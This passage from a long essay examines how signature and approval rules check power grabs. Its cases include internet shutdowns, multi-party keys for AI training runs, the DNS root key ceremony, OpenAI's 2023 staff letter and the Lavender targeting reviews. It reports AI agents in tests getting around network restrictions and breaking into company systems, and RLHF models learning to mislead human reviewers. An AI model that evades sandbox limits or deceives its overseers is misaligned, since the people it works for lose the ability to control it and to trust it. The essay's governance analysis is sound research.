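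Zimbabwe had a better result in January 2019, when the government ordered operators to shut down the internet during protests over fuel prices. The largest operator, Econet, told its customers about the order and said that its local managers faced prison if they disobeyed. Lawyers challenged the order, and within a week the High Court ruled that the minister had no power to issue it. Access came back, although security forces had already killed more than a dozen people.

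Econet helped to end the shutdown by publishing the order it had obeyed, which gave other people something to challenge in court. Of these rules, publication gives the most protection for the effort, because it takes hardly any staff time and works even if every engineer complies. It fails where courts are not independent, and a government can quickly end it by threatening employees, as happened at Telenor. Requiring the regulator to publish each order within an hour could reduce that pressure, because the company's staff would not have to take the risk.

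Legal protection for staff who refuse is worth having, but it would not have helped in Myanmar, where the men giving the orders had overthrown the government that made the laws. It helps more in a slow takeover, when the leader still has to worry about the courts. An engineer who can ask for a shutdown order in writing, and can't be fired for checking it, could cause a delay like the one the airspace officers caused in Seoul. Rafiei lost his post because he delayed, which gives his successor a reason to comply.

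### Emergencies

Governments reply that some emergencies leave no time to collect several signatures. The drones that attacked Russian bomber bases in June 2025 used Russian mobile networks, and Russian authorities have repeatedly cut mobile internet since then. Access Now calls the drone threats "alleged", and the cuts have also coincided with major political events, but the June attack gives governments a genuine reason for concern.

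Cyberattacks are a weaker argument for central control. When attackers flood a hospital's website with traffic, its provider discards traffic to that address, using the same null routing that Iran uses to cut off the whole country. Provider staff do this every day without a minister's approval. A law could let them continue while requiring several approvals before anyone cuts off a city.

A local shutdown that must happen quickly is the harder case. After the London bombings of July 2005, the City of London Police had the operator O2 restrict its network to emergency users within a kilometre of Aldgate station for several hours, and hundreds of thousands of calls failed. The commanders coordinating the response had decided against this because they feared it would cause panic and leave some responders without working phones.

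A sensible rule might let one official order a shutdown in a small area for a few hours, but require that the order be published at once and that a judge approve any extension. However, a sudden coup also needs only a small area and a few hours. On the night of Yoon's attempt, cutting service within one kilometre of the National Assembly could have stopped Lee's livestream. The rule would therefore also need to bar anyone from cutting service around a legislature without its Speaker's consent, or around an election office while staff are counting votes.

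## Compute: requiring several parties to approve large AI runs

Compute is at least as concentrated as Iran's internet access, which the government cut off through one gateway. A law can try to keep the soldiers, clerks and censors who existed in large numbers before automation, but data centres have never needed a mass workforce. Even a very large one has hundreds of permanent staff, or at most a few thousand, and most of them look after power, cooling and broken parts and can't see what the chips are computing. If a site with 500 employees holds 500,000 chips, and each chip does as much office work as one clerk, the site has one employee for every 1,000 clerks it could replace.

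Hiring more technicians would not help, because repairing the machines gives them no veto over what the machines do. Keyholders, people whose approval a rule requires before something can happen, could act as a check. So could the staff who build and operate AI systems, for as long as their employers need them.

Either group could in principle stop a plotter from training a new model, changing a model's safeguards (including whose instructions it follows), or copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

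### Shared keys for chips

Threshold control requires at least k of n keyholders to approve an action. Software can enforce it by refusing to act until it has verified enough digital signatures. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies the idea to training runs. Manufacturers would modify AI chips so that a very large job starts only when all the required parties have signed it. Those parties might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body.

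Licences are one way to build this requirement into hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a scheme in which the provider signs each licence with a private key, and the chip detects forgeries using the matching public key, stored in memory that nobody can alter. A chip whose licence has expired would stop or slow down. A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), seals each chip in a tamper-proof box with a small processor that monitors the chip's instructions and data. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the rules inside the box can change only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, agree.

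No system that requires several parties to approve large AI runs is in use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms for feasibility and put multi-party approval of training runs in the lowest category, "speculative". The mechanism has no prototype, and nobody has settled who would sign or what should happen when a signatory does not answer. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that meter their own computation would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough data centres.

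Governments and cloud companies have cruder tools for overseeing large AI runs. Cloud companies keep billing records and can cut off a customer, governments can restrict chip exports, and inspectors can visit a site. European law places extra safety duties on developers whose training runs exceed 10²⁵ operations, but regulators rely on the developers' own figures for how much computing they used.

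AI companies already divide some duties internally. Anthropic said in May 2025 that two people had to authorise access to the weights of its most closely protected models. In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same commitment. However, *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) concludes that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

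### The internet's root key

Threshold control has worked for years in the domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses computers use. Computers can check that an answer is genuine through a chain of digital signatures that leads up to a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, keeps this key in hardware modules that never connect to a network. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), written by one of the keyholders, explains that the modules can destroy the key if they detect tampering.

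Activating a module takes three of seven outside keyholders, called crypto officers. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires them to come from separate organisations with no affiliation to ICANN, its subsidiary PTI, or Verisign, the company that publishes the root data. Each officer has a key to a safe-deposit box, which opens only if the ceremony's administrator also uses a guard key. The administrator is not allowed to enter the ceremony room without a witness. About four times a year, the officers meet and watch the module sign the keys that the system will use for the next three months. Anyone can follow the ceremony online.

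In February 2020 a safe would not open, which delayed a ceremony by several days. The pandemic then stopped the officers from travelling. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020), four of them sent their box keys to staff, who acted as their surrogates in April. The staff could therefore have met the three-of-seven rule with no outsider in the room. They streamed the ceremony, and they signed keys for three quarters instead of one so that they would not have to repeat it soon. Pavez (2020), who managed the keys, announced the same format for February 2021, with seven local staff.

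In-person ceremonies resumed in 2022, according to a timeline by NOG.fi. The root key change planned for 2021 was delayed by years, partly because of the pandemic and the need to replace hardware. ICANN scheduled it for 11 October 2026.

The rule was probably restored because nobody gained from leaving it suspended. ICANN wants people to trust the root, and the outside officers help create that trust. A government or company racing to train a model would have much more reason to keep using an emergency exception.

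Crypto officers also have an easier job than AI keyholders would. The request is nearly the same every quarter, and they only need to confirm that staff follow the script. AI keyholders would have to judge a run's purpose, and they would have no real veto without information that the developer may want to keep secret.

### The second missile officer

The two-person rule for American nuclear weapons keeps anyone from being alone with a weapon or its launch controls. Each person must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In an underground launch centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also cites permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, as a precedent for shared control of AI training.

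Neither measure restrains the president. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force decided that he did not need to know and discharged him.

Requiring two people to approve access to model weights has the same limit. The rule makes it harder for one employee to steal a model, but two employees who report to the same chief executive will probably both approve if he tells them to. It can restrain a company's leaders only if at least some of the approvers are people they cannot dismiss.

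### The arithmetic of five keys out of nine

Suppose five of nine keyholders must approve a run, each decides independently, and each would approve an illegitimate run with probability 0.3. The chance that an illegitimate run passes is the sum, for j from 5 to 9, of C(9, j) × 0.3ʲ × 0.7⁹⁻ʲ, where C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from nine. That comes to 9.9 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if one person decided alone.

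The rule also tolerates absences. If each keyholder can be reached 90 per cent of the time, fewer than five will be available only 0.09 per cent of the time. A legitimate run that every keyholder supports would therefore almost never fail for lack of signatures, whereas a run that needed one particular keyholder's signature would be held up one time in ten.

These results assume that the keyholders decide independently. Suppose instead that a president appoints three of the nine, who always approve what he wants. He then needs only two of the other six, and his chance of success rises to 58 per cent. With four loyal keyholders it is 83 per cent, and with five he needs no one else.

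Shared pressure can do similar damage even if the president has appointed none of the keyholders. Suppose that in one case out of four he can frighten all nine at once, for instance by claiming that a rival state is about to attack, and that each then approves with probability 0.9. The rest of the time each approves with probability 0.1. Each keyholder's overall chance of approving is still 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. But because the nine now tend to approve or refuse together, the illegitimate run passes 25 per cent of the time.

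| Approvals needed | Illegitimate run passes, independent keyholders | Same, if a leader controls three | Same, under shared pressure | Legitimate run lacks signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 10% | 58% | 25% | 0.09% |
| 6 of 9 | 2.5% | 26% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.4% | 7% | 24% | 5% |
| 8 of 9 | 0.04% | 1% | 19% | 23% |

Raising the threshold works very well against independent keyholders and fairly well against a few loyal ones. It does almost nothing against shared pressure, and it makes absences a serious problem. If the seven root-key officers were each independently available 90 per cent of the time, fewer than three would be available about once in 5,700 ceremonies. But absences can be linked, as when the pandemic kept the officers away from the 41st ceremony.

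### How one company held five keys

Ronin, a network that moves cryptocurrency for the online game *Axie Infinity*, had such a rule in 2022. Five of its nine validators, the computers that hold signing keys, had to approve each withdrawal. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine. In November 2021 a separate organisation that ran a fifth validator let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf during a busy period. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

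On 23 March 2022, attackers who had broken into Sky Mavis used the company's four keys and the leftover permission to steal 173,600 of the cryptocurrency ether and $25.5 million in a digital currency pegged to the dollar. The company noticed six days later, when a user could not withdraw money. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea's Lazarus Group.

Sky Mavis had set the threshold at five because some validators kept falling behind and it did not want them to delay withdrawals. Afterwards it raised the threshold to eight and blamed the theft on having too few validators. The number of owners probably mattered more. If the same company had run 40 validators out of 90, with standing permission to sign for ten others, one break-in would still have been enough to reach a threshold of 50.

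A company could make the same mistake by giving nine executives one key each to an AI run. States could make it too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers letting a country split its votes among several independent representatives, but warns that the government would have an incentive to make them vote as a bloc.

### Which decisions need several signatures

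Most proposals concern large training runs because these use so many chips and so much electricity that they are easy to detect. But a plotter may not need a new model. If a capable one already exists, he can give it different instructions, remove its refusals with a small additional training run, and use the company's chips to run many copies. Ansari lists fine-tuning and the use of extra computing power after training among the known ways to get around legal thresholds based on training compute.

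*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small group could accumulate power unnoticed by using AI systems inside a company without releasing them. Companies use their most advanced systems internally first, possibly with fewer safeguards than customers get, and the public knows very little about that use. The paper recommends limits on which employees can use such systems and for what, a team to supervise that use, and a separate board to oversee decisions about it. Companies would also share some information about internal use with government agencies.

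These proposals separate duties inside a company, so they work only if the board can resist the chief executive. An outside keyholder would add the most protection when someone wants to change whose orders a model obeys, use a version without its normal refusals on a large scale, or move the weights out of the company's control. The argument for requiring outside approval in the first case resembles the argument for split command over military AI. Requiring signatures for these decisions would also protect against a plotter who never trains a model.

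### The 747 signatures at OpenAI

Staff can act as a check without a formal power of approval if their employer cannot operate without them. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board governed the non-profit that controlled the company, and its power to remove him was the main formal check on him.

On Monday employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. About 500 people signed at first. The number passed 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023), and reached 747 out of 770 by the end of the day, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman.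 Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

The letter worked much as Singh thought successful coups do, because the signatures were public and every employee could see that nearly everyone else was joining. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* reported that Microsoft had promised jobs to OpenAI's staff, so leaving was also safe. Staff had other reasons to want stability, including a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, so the employees may not have brought him back on their own.

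This is strong evidence that the staff had leverage, but they used it to restore a chief executive whom the board, the company's formal overseer, had dismissed. The directors had made this easier by giving little explanation for the dismissal. An outside keyholder who refuses to approve a popular project might face the same reaction, so keyholders need to be able to publish their reasons.

Staff have also acted against their own leaders. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter objecting to Project Maven, which analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. When employees protested in 2024 over a cloud contract with Israel, Google dismissed about 50 of them, and in 2025 it dropped its promise about weapons. The employees' leverage lasted less than seven years, although AI had replaced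 few of the engineers.

### As AI does more of the work

Employees have leverage from threatening to leave only while the company needs them, and laboratories now report that AI does much of their work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. The same month OpenAI announced, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

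These figures come from companies that sell AI, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26 per cent. Writing code is also only part of the work. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, and people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours. In a more independent test in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents attempt two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who posed the questions rejected both results.

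The cooperation check still weakens as AI does more of a company's work. In 2023, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed the letter threatening to leave. If AI could do 97 per cent of the company's work, the 23 who didn't sign could do the rest, and the others could leave without stopping anything. In practice, AI wouldn't have to reach 97 per cent, because leaders could hire a few loyal people or pay some of the signers to stay. Hiring rules can't easily prevent this, since a company can keep 770 people on the payroll after it has stopped needing most of them.

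Staff who remain may also understand less of what the systems are doing. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's training and security tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. Employees can't object to a secret project if they mistake its traces for a minor fault. The incident also points to a risk for threshold control, because agents that can break into the software that checks signatures may not need the keyholders.

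### What approval would cost, and why rivals might drop it

Keyholders' salaries would cost very little. If a company plans 50 large runs or major changes a year and nine keyholders spend two days on each, that takes 900 working days, or about four full-time people. Delay could cost far more, since a group of data centres that costs $10 billion a year wastes about $27 million every day it sits idle. But most reviews need not leave chips idle, because engineers plan large runs weeks ahead and the chips can do other work while keyholders decide. For routine changes, which engineers may make hundreds of times a week, a second employee's approval is enough.

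Competition is the greater danger to an approval rule. The heads of the largest laboratories said in September 2026 that progress was too fast, and that none of them could slow down alone. Amodei added that democracies feel a need to stay ahead of China. Companies also have financial reasons not to slow down. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic had agreed to compute deals worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. A rule that regularly delayed training would face all of this pressure.

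A rule about who controls a model could last longer than a rule about how fast companies build it. If OpenAI needed outside approval before changing whose orders its models obey, rivals would gain little, because the requirement would not make the models weaker. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest an even smaller first step, in which each laboratory publishes who can stop a run and whether anyone has ever used or tested that power. One company could do this without waiting for the others, although publication alone gives nobody a veto.

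States would find it harder to bind one another. The paper on security applications of flexHEGs argues that an agreement based on verification may be more stable than one that builds binding rules into the chips, because a country that catches a rival cheating can respond at once. It also suggests that a perceived risk of catastrophe of 10 per cent or more could keep both sides in the agreement, though its model is simple. A country's neighbours have less to fear from a power grab inside it than from a catastrophe, so they have less reason to insist on rules against one.

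### When the approval system is the prize

Control over computing is still fairly widely distributed, and a national approval system would concentrate it. If every large run needs five of nine signatures, a president who controls five keyholders can approve his own projects and block everyone else's. Without the system, he could not use it to stop a rival company, a university or a newspaper that rents chips. A captured approval system is therefore worse than none, much as Iran's single internet gateway is worse than many independent providers.

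Raising the threshold makes one form of capture easier, because anyone who controls n − k + 1 keyholders can block every run. Blocking takes five keyholders under a 5-of-9 rule but three under a 7-of-9 rule. Under the 7-of-9 rule, the president with three loyal appointees would find it much harder to get his own run approved, but he could block all other runs until their owners agreed to help him.

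Remote control of chips carries the same risk. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that hackers, or an AI system acting against its owners' wishes, could misuse a mechanism for disabling chips. It also warns that giving many parties a veto can block useful progress. Ansari expects many states to reject any arrangement that lets one authority switch off their machines.

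FlexHEG researchers have tried to keep any single approver from stopping the system by refusing to sign. In their basic version, a change to the rules needs every approver's signature and expires after perhaps three months, but a majority can extend the existing rules. Small clusters could always run. A licence to operate larger ones could come from any one of several major states, so disabling them in a given country would require all of those states to refuse.

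This would protect countries from one another but do little to stop a president from seizing power at home, because his own government could license his chips. It would constrain him only if the domestic signature also depended on people he did not appoint, such as judges, legislators from several parties or officials with fixed terms. Keyholders could also be limited to decisions about a company's most powerful models, with no power over ordinary users of computing. If each company had its own group of keyholders, capturing one group would not give him control over the others, although if he could threaten them all, he would still have to be stopped by other means.

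## Human approval that no longer decides: the Lavender targeting system

Judges who grant warrants, staff who check postal ballots and keyholders who approve AI runs protect a society only if they can say no in practice. During the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, Israeli intelligence officers formally had to approve targets whom a system called Lavender had marked as militants. Some of those officers said this approval had become a formality that took about 20 seconds. Lavender was used in a war, not a power grab, but a leader who wanted to detain thousands of opponents could use the same arrangement, with software picking the names and officials signing off on them.

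### What the officers described

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024) relies on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said the army gave the software data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and the software then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled those members. Anyone above a threshold became a potential target. At its peak the list held about 37,000 people, most of them alleged junior members.

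In earlier wars an officer had to cross-check the evidence that a man was a senior commander, find his home and learn when he was in it. After the Hamas attack of 7 October the Israeli army decided to target members of every rank, which made this process far too slow. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's results by hand and found that 90 per cent of the people it had identified had links to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them.

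A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the person was a man, usually by listening to a voice, because the two groups' military wings have no women. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The check could not catch cases where a militant had given his phone to a son or brother, and B. said most of Lavender's errors were of this kind. Officers still had to consider how many civilians a strike would kill, but two of the six said that early in the war the army allowed 15 or 20 deaths for each junior target.

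A 10 per cent error rate on a list of 37,000 people implies roughly 3,700 mistakes. That figure counts people wrongly listed, not people killed, and *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that nobody has independently audited the error rate. The rate also depended on the threshold, which B. said officers lowered on days when they ran short of targets. B. also said that a looser definition brought in police and civil defence workers.

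Fitting the threshold to the available aircraft shows that the army's capacity to bomb helped decide who counted as a militant. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak argues that it also shows the scores never justified the strikes. That goes too far, since a lower threshold adds weaker cases without making the strong ones wrong.

### The military's reply

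The Israeli military, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), calls these reports false. The IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that helps analysts connect existing intelligence. IDF rules require an analyst to examine each target independently, an authorised intelligence officer to approve the identification, and a commander to decide on the strike. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

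That last denial is hard to accept because +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of data science at the eavesdropping agency Unit 8200 described a system that learned from known militants and ranked other people by how similar they were to them. The two accounts of how officers reviewed targets conflict less than they seem to, since the military describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did.

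All six officers are anonymous, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts. The Guardian published the same testimony, so its report is not separate confirmation. The Washington Post's investigation, reprinted by the NZ Herald, is better corroboration because it drew on documents and more than a dozen people. It found that vetting a target took from three minutes to five hours. The army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender result but cut this to one when the war began. One person said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male. So 20 seconds was probably the low end of a wide range, but both investigations found that real checking sometimes stopped altogether.

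In September 2026 the documentary *NAZA* added testimony from 24 more anonymous insiders. The film builds on the earlier reporting, much of it by co-director Yuval Abraham (The New Indian Express, *Oscar-winning Israeli filmmakers' documentary on Gaza war premieres at Venice Film Festival*). The military replied that nobody could verify the speakers' identities and that "human personnel only" select and approve strikes (The Times of Israel, *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza*).

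The evidence from the 2026 war with Iran is thinner. The US military has confirmed using AI tools there. Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days. But Hehir is campaigning for binding limits on AI weapons, and no firm public evidence shows how many of the targets AI proposed or how long anyone spent reviewing them.

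### How reviewers lose the veto

The simplest way is to give them too many cases. The table shows what it takes to review 1,000 cases a day.

| Time per case | Hours of review a day | People on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 50 | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 63 |
| 5 hours | 5,000 | 625 |

In all four rows, a government could truthfully say that a person approved every case. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, said that even 50 targets a day are hard to vet well, according to Forbes BiH's *Izraelski sistem identifikovao 850.000 navodnih meta*. He was responding to a presentation by the arms company Elbit Systems that seemed to show its command software had identified 850,000 targets in just over two years, or about 1,000 a day. Elbit later said that the figure counted activity in the system.

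A shortage of staff does not fully explain the 20-second checks. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the army's target centre. If each worked eight hours a day, together they could supply 2,400 hours. Spending half an hour on each of the 37,000 names would have taken all of them about eight days, and spending five hours on each would have taken eleven weeks. The army could have made time for a modest check by waiting or by marking fewer people. One of +972 Magazine's sources defended the choice, saying that a junior militant wasn't worth the manpower.

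Reviewers also need information that does not come from the system they are reviewing. The Post reported that senior commanders were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. Adding reviewers does not help if they all read the same summary. Three reviewers who each miss half the mistakes let one in eight through if they err independently, but if they all miss the same ones, they let half through, the same as a single reviewer.

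Blame also affects which targets officers approve. B. recalled superiors shouting "Bring us more targets", but none of the officers described anyone getting into trouble for approving a wrong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer loses 2 points whenever she rejects a genuine target. She loses 20 points for approving a mistaken one, but only one time in 20, because people usually blame the software. If she thinks a case has probability p of being a mistake, she loses 2(1 − p) points on average by rejecting it and p points by approving it. She therefore rejects it only when p is above two-thirds, and will approve some strikes that she thinks are probably mistakes. If she lost only 0.2 points for a wrong rejection, she would reject whenever p was above one in six.

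Finally, people lose the skills they need to disagree. Under the commander who championed AI, Unit 8200 cut its Arabic specialists, and analysts found it harder to take warnings to senior commanders, the Post's sources said. In medicine, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before they began using it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study did not assign patients at random, so something else may explain part of the drop.

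A machine's recommendation can also make it easier to take part. B. trusted the software more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and added: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." He has a point about grieving soldiers, since relying on statistics may sometimes spare people whom an angry soldier would kill. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) uses the term "moral buffer" for the way automation separates people from responsibility. This separation weakens the cooperation check, which depends on people feeling responsible for what they are about to do.

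### What experiments show

Psychologists call the tendency to follow a machine against other evidence automation bias, but not every experiment finds it. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three studies in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants read a prediction about teachers' performance, along with evidence that contradicted it, and decided whose contract to end. They followed the prediction no more often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But this was shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm, so the civil servants may have been unusually wary. Unlike B., they also had contrary evidence in front of them.

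*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from a human or an AI, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Brief training could therefore make reviewers worse. However, the participants were members of the public, and soldiers may behave differently.

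Studies of language models give stronger grounds for concern. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, six written cases to diagnose with suggestions from ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions shown to half the doctors. All the doctors were free to ignore the suggestions, but those shown the errors scored 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for the others. The sample is small, but the doctors had the expertise to spot the errors.

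Training can also make a model better at convincing reviewers that its wrong answers are right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes per question to judge the answers. The training raised the rate at which reviewers accepted wrong answers by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming, but it did not make the models better at the tasks.

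Outside the laboratory, Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming tool Claude Code approved 93 per cent of its requests for permission to act. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic also found that new users let the tool act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users interrupted it more often, which suggests that they had moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. That may work well for software, where a programmer can undo a mistake, but it is riskier for military strikes, which are irreversible.

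### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. The policies therefore give false reassurance. Agencies can adopt flawed systems on the assumption that a person will catch the errors, then blame that person when something goes wrong. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all, show with evidence that its staff can oversee it, and submit both arguments to public review.

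The debate over Lavender supports his point about reassurance, because the military answers its critics largely by describing the human steps in the process. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, likewise warns that putting a person in front of a machine creates a "false sense of security". Unlike him, she trusts armies to manage the problem through testing, training and clear responsibility.

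Still, reviewers do catch errors in the right conditions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores calls to a child-abuse hotline, and staff decide which families to investigate. For a time, a fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, though nobody had told them about the fault. The staff had heard the calls themselves and could look up the families' records.

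Design can also reduce overreliance on AI. In an experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) did this by, for example, making participants decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. Participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. Good review is therefore possible, but it is slow and its users dislike it, so a government in a hurry may be quick to remove it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

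European law already reflects much of this. Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Governments may waive this for policing and border control where they consider it disproportionate. The Act also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

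The law addresses authority and skill fairly well, but it sets no minimum time per case, does not require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch, and does little to protect an official who says no too often. It also exempts military, defence and national security uses, so it would not cover Lavender.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as policing, welfare and elections, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Pressure to ease the burden on companies delayed the requirement for human oversight by at least 16 months.

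### Testing whether a veto is real

An outsider can check a review procedure without seeing every case. The easiest figure to collect is the share of cases that reviewers refuse. If a system is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and reviewers refuse 1 per cent, nine in ten mistakes get through even if every refusal is correct.

A low rejection rate does not necessarily mean that reviewers approve requests automatically, however. Between 1979 and 2012, the American court that authorises intelligence surveillance rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications. But in 2013 its presiding judge reported that over three months the court's questions had led to substantial changes in 24 per cent of applications. A useful count would be public and include requests that officials changed or withdrew.

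Logs of the time spent on each case are harder to explain away. A median of 20 seconds shows that reviewers were not reading the evidence. A longer median is weaker evidence that they were, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. A limit on cases per person is therefore better than a minimum time on screen.

The best evidence of whether reviewers still decide anything comes from planting wrong cases and seeing who stops them. Airport security software does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Planting cases also keeps reviewers alert, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images for target objects missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

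Thirty planted cases are enough for a useful test. Reviewers who catch nine in ten have about a 4 per cent chance (0.9³⁰) of catching all 30, so a perfect score is good evidence that they do better. To test whether reviewers would resist a power grab, some planted cases should be illegitimate rather than mistaken, such as a journalist's name in a list of suspected tax cheats. A court or auditor would have to plant them, because a leader who wants compliant reviewers will not test for disobedience. The court or auditor would also need a reliable way to withdraw any planted name that reviewers approved.

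The best way to judge whether people who refuse are protected is to look at what happened to the last few who did. If they lost promotions or were transferred, the others will have noticed. The treatment of people who spoke out about Gaza is discouraging. UA.News' *NAZA Premieres in Venice Featuring Testimony From Israeli Military Personnel* reports that Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, called for the 24 insiders in the documentary to be held accountable. According to Jaffa (2026), in *Gaza documentary that received 'longest ever Venice ovation'*, the culture minister accused the filmmakers of treason and said he would move to revoke their citizenship. An officer deciding whether to reject a target would probably not distinguish sharply between doing that and speaking to a filmmaker.

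What happens when nobody approves also matters. Under Robodebt, a recipient's silence led to a debt. In Seoul, the airspace officers delayed the helicopters by withholding clearance.

Stopping by default is the wrong rule for some machines. Kahn notes that American F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the controls during a catapult launch because the computer flies the launch better than they do. Air defence is another exception. But little is lost if an arrest, the freezing of a bank account or a planned strike on a private house waits until someone has signed. The rule also protects timid officials, who can delay an order without having to refuse it, by asking for another document or going home sick.

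## Deliberate inefficiency in constitutions: INS v. Chadha and the price of slow government

A rule requiring someone's signature before a government can act slows that government every day to prevent an abuse that may never come. Constitutions contain many such rules. The best-known argument for accepting the delay comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a dispute over whether one man could stay in the country.

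### How the House cancelled a decision

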